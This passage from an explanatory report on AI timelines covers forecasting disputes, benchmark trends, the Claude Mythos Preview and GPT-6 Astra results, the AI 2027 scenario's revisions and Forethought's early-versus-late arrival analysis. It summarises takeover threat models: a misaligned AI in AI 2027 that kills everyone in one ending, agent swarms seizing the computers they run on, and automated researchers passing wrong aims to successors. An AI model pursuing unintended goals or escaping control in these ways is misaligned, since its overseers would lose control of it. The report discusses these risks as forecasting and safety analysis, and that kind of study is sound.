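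The two men found few near-term events on which their forecasts differed. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favors Yudkowsky only slightly, because he had thought the result about twice as likely as Christiano had. The steady rise of broad indexes such as the ECI looks more like what Christiano expects, but it can't refute Yudkowsky, who expects the jump to come later.

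### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts also searched for jumps in a few dozen technological trends and published its results in 2020. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons brought several thousand years of progress in the energy explosives release per kilogram. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a message from days to hours or less.

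Some of the jumps needed no new principle. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far bigger than any ship before it, and nobody built a longer one for about 40 years. A company that pays for an unusually large training run could produce the same pattern, a jump followed by a wait until the trend catches up.

The study shows that large jumps happen, but its rate of ten in a few dozen trends overstates how common they are, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps and chose some of the trends where it suspected one. The jumps people now debate in AI are much smaller. The one from reasoning models was worth nine months of progress rather than a century, though nine months could still matter a great deal if the threshold is only two years away.

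### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported that its models had started to improve faster. In the model's system card, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the AECI scores of its best models, one before a breakpoint and one after it. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic used as the breakpoint.

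The range is so wide because a single high score raises the slope more over a short period. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which is about five months ahead. That lead makes the recent slope about 2.2 times the old one when measured over the four and a half months since Claude Opus 4.5, and about 3.6 times when measured over the two months since Opus 4.6. The lead is the same in both cases, so five months is a more useful description than either ratio. The score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for the model.

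The highest score by any company on Epoch AI's own index showed no comparable change. Epoch AI found that this record rose in a straight line, at 14 points a year, from September 2024 to the summer of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released after that analysis, scored 167, less than 2 points above the line. From GPT-5 to Astra, the pace was about 16 points a year.

Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, although Epoch AI had no score for the model. He relied on a chart by Ramez Naam, and a reader of Todd's article pointed out that Naam had converted Anthropic's own AECI figures to Epoch AI's scale. Marcus was therefore not using an independent measurement. He and Anthropic reached different conclusions from largely the same scores because Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier models, while Naam's chart also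 included models from OpenAI and Google.

The two conclusions can both be true if Anthropic had been behind and caught up. Todd reports an estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview, which he thinks is slightly too high. The other scores in the table are from Epoch AI.

| Anthropic model | Released or announced | ECI | Compared with the line for the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | about 4 points below |
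| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 2 below |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 | about 1.5 above |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | about 0.5 above |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | about 2 below |

Mythos was a jump for Anthropic but hardly one for the field. Anthropic gained nearly 6 points relative to the trend line in under five months. But at 14 points a year, a lead of 1.5 points is only about five or six weeks of progress, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. The conversion may hide some progress, however, because Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, which matter more for automating research.

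Todd also proposed a test. If Mythos was six months of progress in two months, it should have an 80% time horizon of around six hours. METR's May results included Mythos, and the record was 3 hours 6 minutes, about half of that.

Feedback was probably not the cause. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the models available at the time had given them little help. Anthropic couldn't publish the details. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

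Todd considers a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute more likely. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. He calculates that a labour uplift of 1.6 would have made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain the gain. Anthropic (2026) reported in late May that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview, which also fits a one-off step, although Opus models are smaller and may not be a fair test.

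### One model, two scores

The other candidate from 2026 is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% in two tests on the same games.

The tests used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a game. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long sessions so they fit in the model's memory.

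The adapter mattered more than how long Astra reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the same two features also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

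OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure. Many people then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about two months after Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in between, so even this rise was not a single jump.

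ARC Prize still calls Astra a noticeable "step-function change" in capability. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world doesn't. It also noticed that models tend either to understand a game or not, and that those that do play about as efficiently as people. On such a test, a moderate improvement in working out the rules can turn many failures into successes at once. The benchmark was also only about six months old, so there is no long trend for estimating how many months of progress the gain represents.

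Astra already had the ability to solve nearly all the games, but it needed a change to the harness, the software around the model, to do so. If research agents lose track of long projects for similar reasons, a company could improve them suddenly without training a new model.

### A step or a lasting acceleration?

A one-off jump leaves later models about the same distance above the old trend line, while a lasting acceleration keeps widening the gap. Suppose the old trend rises by 14 points a year. A one-off jump might put new models 5 points above it immediately, while a doubled pace would put them 14 points above it after a year. The two would produce the same score after about four months, but by nine months the doubled pace would produce a score 5.5 points higher. In September 2026, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record extended about 5.5 points above its trend line, so it would take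 roughly nine months before a single new model could distinguish an acceleration from a jump. Several strong models in a row could do so sooner.

The dates also have to be right. Going by release dates can make a delayed release look like a jump, and looking only at public models may hide an acceleration that has already begun. Frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI checked its results with scores filled in for the days between releases. Several accelerating curves still did about equally well.

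A finding is more convincing if it holds when the breakpoint is changed. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the break in April 2024 and found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The later one put it in September 2024 and found a rise from 6 to 14. Their estimates of the present pace are close, whereas Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview more than doubled when the breakpoint moved by a few months.

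The cause of an acceleration also affects whether it lasts. A larger training run brings a lasting acceleration only if the company can keep increasing compute at the new rate. If AI labour is responsible, the faster pace should hold even when compute grows no faster than before, and it should rise again as AI takes over more of the work. Scores from several developers would help rule out one company catching up with the others. Anthropic's unreleased models suggest a lasting change at that company, but the public record across all companies was not yet rising faster by September 2026. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 at the start of 2027 and 177 by July. If the whole field doubled its pace in January, the record in July would be about 184.

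## Why do some forecasters single out 2027?

The year comes from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025 about how AI might take over AI research and then much else. Over the following year they moved their own dates later. In November 2026, after METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, they returned to 2027. Several prominent people outside the group also switched to much earlier dates.

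### What *AI 2027* predicted

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents take over much of its coding in early 2026. Around mid-2026, the Chinese government merges its companies' AI research into a national project, and early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher by about September, after which its staff struggle to follow the work. A leak then suggests that the newest AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down.

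The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and keeps control of its AI, but a few dozen technology executives and government officials end up with most of the power.

The authors meant some of this as a forecast and some as illustration. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that on the most important points, such as the timeline, misalignment and the government's involvement, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to choose particular goals for the AI, and Lifland recalls that they gave the ones they chose a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%.

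Even in April 2025, the AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

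Writing a story one step at a time also tends to make it too fast, as a reader of the group's forecasts pointed out. Suppose a story has six stages, and each most likely takes three months but takes six on average, because delays can be very long. An author who always writes down the most likely time gets a total of 18 months. But if the stages don't affect each other and their lengths follow a gamma distribution, a standard curve for such delays, the most likely total is 33 months. One of the authors had said that, when they published the story, most of them thought the single most likely year was around 2027 or 2028. The reader suspected that they had reached such dates one step at a time, which would make those dates too early as well. This is a good reason not to treat any step-by-step scenario as a central estimate.

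The authors also continued to disagree with each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which predates METR's report, Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He gave a 50% chance that such an AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of its arrival. He called the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking.

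### Later dates, then earlier ones

The group's later forecasts are easy to misread because the milestone changes from one to the next.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
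| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts in December 2025, and it attributes the change mostly to better modelling of how automation speeds up research, not to disappointing AI progress that year. In April 2026 it brought them forward, largely because of new data. METR had switched to its larger set of tasks and tested more models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he also lowered the 80% horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. The project also gave a little weight to the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and to the continued predictions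 of imminent automation by some researchers at AI companies.

In August the dates for an Automated Coder moved only slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project had added two methods to the one that used time horizons. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coders. The other uses revenue, which at the leading company had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn by the time it had an Automated Coder, then use that trend to work out how many more points AI would need. If the guess were ten times present revenue, AI would need another 15 points, about a year of progress at the recent rate. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so it is a loose guide to what AI can do.

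Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues changed their forecasts. In April he had expected an Automated Coder in mid-2028, but now he expected a harder milestone before that date.

### How closely has the world followed the story?

The group has also checked which of the story's events have happened and how late they were. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that the world is moving at 65% of the story's pace. At that pace, an event set two years after publication would take about three years, and an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

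Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which aren't directly related to what AI can do in practice. By the group's own figures, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, and the revenue of leading AI companies was 80% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had kept growing since the grading and was now above the prediction.

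By August the overall estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures the authors used and how they combined them. They used 75%, which put an Automated Coder in mid-2027; 60% would have put it in early 2028. The speed-up of research still lagged far behind the other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

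Some of the story's events matched reality better than others. The authors think their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They think the next chapter, on China's awakening, was less accurate, since they had seen no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects. The six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models looked about right to them. But by this point in the story, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled staff, and the authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI can protect themselves that well if AI agents are counted among the attackers.

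Two forecasters could therefore agree on a single pace of 75% and disagree completely about whether the AI part of the story was on schedule. The speed-up of research matters most for the threshold, and until the autumn of 2026 it was one of the measures that matched the story least well. METR's report reversed this. According to Lifland and colleagues, if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is now five months ahead of the story, in which OpenBrain does not reach the same speed-up until about April 2027.

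### The November update

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace is about 2 times the old rate with AI's help and would be about 1.2 times without it, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues built their 10 November update around this figure. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would change the overall conclusion.

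They used six methods to date a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | AI's present taste is hard to measure |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may overstate the uplift |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own models rate the work |
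| Extend the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | It assumes that the gain itself keeps growing |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | It assumes that software progress feeds on itself |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 | The model had not expected METR's result |

The forecasters estimate how good AI's research taste, or judgement, is now, assume it keeps improving at its recent pace without speeding up, and calculate when it will match that of the best human researchers. In a made-up example, if AI were now as good as the median researcher, the best researcher were three standard deviations better, and AI gained four standard deviations a year, it would catch up in nine months. The forecasters' actual result is September or July 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in their inputs.

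The forecast date depends heavily on how good AI's research judgement already is, and it moves later if that judgement is well below a median researcher's on real projects. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. In the open-ended test by Kirgis and colleagues, which used an older model, the agents dropped good ideas after weak experiments.

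**Labour uplift.** Extrapolating the growth in staff's self-reported uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028. The forecasters suspect that a plain exponential is too cautious, which would make this date too late, and that staff overstate the uplift, which would make it too early.

Extrapolating the growth at each level of Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives a date of late 2027 for automated AI research. Claude leading a high share of the work would not be enough, because people still supervise that work. Their supervision would also have to end.

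Each extra ECI point seems to multiply labour uplift by more than the previous one did. If one point used to add 5% and now adds 10%, a forecaster can project that it will soon add 15%. This method gives December 2027 if the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff is accurate, and July 2027 if AI did no meaningful automation a year ago. A lower estimate of past automation leads to an earlier date because it implies a steeper recent rise.

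In Tom Davidson's toy model, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can sustain its own acceleration. Nobody has established that it can, as the estimates of r showed.

These six methods overlap more than they appear to, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic, either staff reports, the company's own index or METR's assessment. A single mistake about Anthropic would therefore move several dates together. Agreement between methods was also a poor guide in August.

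### Filtering a model that was surprised

The sixth method starts with many random runs of the AI Futures Model. The forecasters throw away every run in which AI's contribution to the pace in November 2026 doesn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027.

The date is so early because in the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation keeps speeding up progress from there. The forecasters also tried a second condition, that progress in May was only 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. This moves the date later because, although a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, the speedup grew faster in most of the runs that met the first condition.

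But a speed-up of 1.7 by November was very unlikely under the model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of the August runs had reached it by then. Filtering selects these extreme runs but keeps the model's equations and its ranges for the settings. That makes sense if the model is right and something unlikely has happened, but much less if the model is wrong.

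Suppose a forecaster thought in August that there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a 1.7-fold speed-up had a 30% chance of happening if it was and a 4% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should raise that 10% to about 45%, because 0.1 × 0.3 is nearly as large as 0.9 × 0.04.

If the model is wrong, its forecast could be too early or too late. METR's interviews suggested that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mostly as an assistant. If assistants can speed up research more than the model allows, a 1.7-fold speed-up does not imply that AI is close to replacing the researchers, and February 2027 is much too early. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's error but reached no firm conclusions.

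METR's estimate might also be too high. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. When a noisy measurement differs from most earlier expectations, the truth usually lies between the two. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times the old rate, and filtering on the smaller AI contribution this implies would keep many more ordinary runs.

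The forecasters say a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive sometime in 2027, though they did not adopt February as their own date. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The linear extrapolation of research taste supports 2027 better than the filtered model does, because it doesn't depend on the model being right about how automation speeds up progress.

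All these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible, rather than what will happen. The group also wants companies to pause or slow down. If companies do, the milestone could come years later without showing that the forecast was mistaken.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel explains why he now thinks AI will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI that is at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

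Patel bases his view partly on METR's report and the companies' own figures, but his main argument is about mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved these problems without those abilities.

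He then argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for its new ideas, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. A patient search through known ideas could therefore be very valuable. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of his, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism.

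The transformer example relies on hindsight. In 2015 nobody knew which of many promising ideas to combine, and AI still lacks the skill of choosing between them. Testing is a bigger difference between mathematics and AI research, since a computer can check a formal proof without training a model. Patel's argument is strongest for work such as writing kernels, where tests take little compute, and weakest for choices about the largest training runs.

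Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers a reader who used AI at work every day and saw no sign that it could do everything. Patel had himself argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job, and he still rejects the view that a model like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

### Christiano's one in three

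Paul Christiano's statements attracted more attention, partly because he had argued for years that change would build up visibly and partly because he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. In an interview published on 16 November as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. By superintelligence he means AI much better than humans at almost everything, a much higher bar than a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as putting the risk of losing control of AI over that year at significantly more than 10%, again if developers go ahead at full speed.

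He had changed his mind over the previous two months because of how well AI did at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of evidence from Anthropic and METR that the pace had roughly doubled, even after allowing for diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. He also said his earlier forecasts had been too slow even before this evidence.

Like Patel, Christiano treats mathematics as a preview. In one of his Hinton Lectures that month, he said AI had brought more advances in October than in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but thought the money and attention going into automating it would partly make up for this. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four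 years.

Headlines made these views sound more certain than they are. According to the interview's title, AI that could overthrow the government may be 12 months away, but a one-in-three chance means it probably isn't.

### Who doubts 2027?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the November forecasts moved in the right direction but too far. He sees a little under a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. METR's result didn't surprise him. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and that people who changed their forecasts a lot in November should have made much of that change earlier.

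Ege Erdil, who had argued in 2025 that the wait would be several decades, discussed the question with Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought this was not a huge difference. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

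| Forecaster, 2026 | What would happen | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Likely |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028 | 35 to 65% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | A little under 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence by November 2027 | About 33% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
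| Erdil | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |

Every forecast here except Patel's is either explicitly conditional on there being no slowdown or pause, or part of a debate about whether to have one, and even Patel was writing about a race in progress. The percentages can't simply be ranked, because they are for very different milestones. Christiano's 33% for superintelligence is arguably closer to the AI Futures Project's view than Mowshowitz's higher figure for an easier milestone.

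Ramez Naam rejects the evidence behind the early dates. Using figures from OpenAI and Google, he argues that the original *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's time horizons from ECI scores both greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete in real research. He uses little or nothing from Anthropic, because it hasn't published comparable figures, while the November forecasts rely mostly on Anthropic.

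They could also both be right about the present. A researcher whose assistant needs help every 15 minutes might still get far more done than before. They would then disagree about what comes next, since speeding up researchers' work doesn't guarantee that AI will soon do it without them. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how often its models succeed at its researchers' real requests and how long each request would take a person.

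Secrecy makes the dispute hard to resolve. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that METR's report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The forecasters also belong to a small community that reads the same reports and shares many assumptions. Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married. Several of them changed their minds in the same fortnight, but this is less persuasive than the same number of independent judgements would be. According to Mother Jones, even most of that community still thinks the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

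Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* that if 2027 passes quietly, those who warned about it should lose some credibility but not all, because events come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median date half the time. That is fair to Christiano, who put the chance at one in three. The AI Futures Project called 2027 likely, so it should lose more credibility if companies go at full speed all year and still plainly need their researchers.

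### What "decisive" would mean

A year could be decisive if companies and governments made choices about security, safety or the pace of AI development that they could not easily undo, even if AI did not transform the world that year.

Security is the clearest case because someone who steals a model's weights can copy and run the model, and its developer can't take it back. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal at least the recipe for training a Superhuman AI Researcher if a company built one soon.

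The safety question is when to let AI build its successors. If the first automated researchers have subtly wrong aims, they may pass those aims on to later models, and by then people may no longer understand the work well enough to notice. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, which means relying on systems that nobody yet knows how to check.

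Christiano argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) for slowing down now so that companies and governments have the security and oversight to stop later, when stopping would matter most. A company that pauses needlessly loses time and perhaps its lead, but it can start again. The company may not be able to stop a swarm of AI agents that have already taken over the computers they run on.

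Mowshowitz uses "the point of no return" to mean the moment when human decisions stop making a practical difference, which could come well before anyone saw an AI take control. He thinks humanity is unlikely to pass that point in 2027, but realistically could. Lifland is more worried and fears that people might lose control of their future within three to twelve months.

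## Would a late arrival differ from an early one, and how can one prepare for both?

A company that reaches the threshold in 2045 will probably have far more computing power than one that reaches it in 2027, and the society around it will have used AI for decades. Whether progress would then speed up more or less abruptly than after an early arrival depends largely on why the threshold took so long to reach. Some preparations are worth making whatever the date, while others would take too many years to help if the threshold is reached in 2027.

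### Does the date affect the speed?

With more chips, a company could run more automated researchers as soon as the technology arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million now, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day, and Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Models produced about that many in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as present models.

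If computing power grew by only 25% a year between 2027 and 2045, it would rise about 55-fold, and the same calculation would give a billion researchers. But the company's software would also be much better by then, and the easiest improvements would be gone. The feedback equation for software progress shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the late company can run m times as many researchers as the early one, and its software is n times as good when it reaches the threshold. Its progress starts out faster only if

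m^r > n

where r is the return to software research. If r is 1, what matters is whether the number of researchers or the quality of the software has grown more during the wait. A 55-fold rise in researchers would outweigh a tenfold improvement in software but not a thousandfold one. This leaves out experiments, which the extra chips might also speed up.

Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff after a long wait. One is that research that was hard before the threshold will probably stay hard after it. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with central estimates for r and a first doubling of software quality in 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. If ideas had become so scarce that the first doubling took a year, the same tenfold rise would take nearly four years, even with the same r.

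This reason applies only if the threshold arrives late because the research is hard. A treaty could also delay it by ten years without making the research any harder.

Forethought's other reason is that AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these, and AI will probably take it over first. An early intelligence explosion would therefore run mostly on software, while a late one would depend more on building factories. That makes sense if AI had already automated software research and the resulting feedback loop had been too weak to cause an explosion by itself. It fits less well with Forethought's scenarios, which it dates by the full automation of AI research. If that happens only in 2045, the fast software loop also starts in 2045, and AI that already designs chips and runs factories could make it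 even faster.

| Why the threshold came late | Likely effect on takeoff |
|---|---|
| Each improvement took more research than expected | Slower, because later improvements are probably hard too |
| Money, electricity or chips ran short | Slower, because experiments are still scarce |
| One essential method was missing | Faster, if companies kept building data centres while they looked for it |
| Companies or governments limited training but not chip production | Faster once the limits end |

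If automating AI research takes twenty years, the most natural explanation is that it is difficult, so a slower takeoff seems somewhat more likely in the late scenario. But it would be unwise to count on one, because the last two rows describe ordinary ways for the threshold to come late, and in both of them a large stock of chips would already exist when the first automated researchers arrived.

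### Three possible worlds

Forethought compares worlds in which companies have fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely leader** | One of today's leading American companies | Probably an American company or government project, but China has a substantial chance | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| **AI in society** | Little use in government or in most industries outside software | About a decade of wider use | A long-established part of the economy |
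| **Safety research** | Plenty of private money but little time to spend it, and no major US government funding | Eight more years of work | Eighteen more years of work, but perhaps few good uses for extra money |
| **Influence of today's safety researchers** | Close ties to the leading companies | Weaker if other companies or a government take over | Weakest if a Chinese project leads |

The middle case could follow a brief "AI winter", in which current methods reach their limits and investors lose interest, or years of steady but slower progress.

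A later arrival would give society more time to prepare, and a slower takeoff would let people use human-level AI systems to help solve problems before much more capable ones arrived. But a later arrival would also mean more years in which AI could help somebody engineer a pandemic before good defences existed. Present models may be unusually safe, because they learn from human writing and pick up a good understanding of human values. A later system might learn mostly by trial and error, which would make it harder to steer.

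Two Forethought researchers estimated some of these differences. One gave the United States a 95% chance of beating China to AGI in the 2027 world, 80% in the 2035 world and 50% in the 2045 world. The other worried more about early power grabs at home, and put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% in the 2027 world and 7% in the 2045 world. By their estimates, if humanity avoided an AI takeover, the long-term future would be 30 to 50% better in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and roughly 55 to 90% better than in the 2045 world.

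Those rankings are fragile. The two researchers' absolute scores differed by a factor of three to five, and they admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They mainly learned that they had underrated the growing chance that an authoritarian government leads.

### When does effort count most?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that they should concentrate on the early scenario even if it isn't the most likely one. Their reasons are that few others are preparing for it, and that AI systems are more likely to take control when there is less time to prevent it. Forethought uses the term *leverage* for how much difference effort makes in a scenario, and treats it separately from how likely the scenario is.

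It replies that a longer wait also has advantages. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years of that growth would give it two to six times the resources, and its members would understand the problem better. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. If that future is worth one and a half times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 would have more leverage in 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points then.

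Which arrival date to prepare for depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today may well be right to focus on an early arrival, because skilled people are the scarcest resource if the threshold comes soon. That focus probably doesn't suit funders, since new organisations take years to build and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. Forethought thinks funders should aim nearer to 2035. People working on other problems, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, should plan for ten years or more, because those problems matter only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if the threshold comes late.

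Anyone acting on this also has to consider how likely each scenario is. A funder whose money would do one and a half times as much good in the 2035 world should value the two scenarios equally if the early one is one and a half times as likely. Forethought published its note in January 2026, ten months before several forecasters moved their dates to 2027. Anyone who accepts those forecasts has a good reason to favour preparing for an early arrival, even if Forethought is right about leverage, but someone who trusts the surveys with medians around 2050 does not have that reason.

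Preparing for the early scenario first is also easier to correct. If 2027 passes without AI reaching the threshold, the researchers who prepared for it can move on to slower projects, whereas a plan that needs ten years is of little use if AI reaches the threshold in one. The drawback is that the slower projects start late, and Forethought warns that some of them can't be postponed without some loss.

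### What helps in both scenarios?

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues set out three priorities for governments: seeing how far companies have automated AI research, being able to steer or restrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one.

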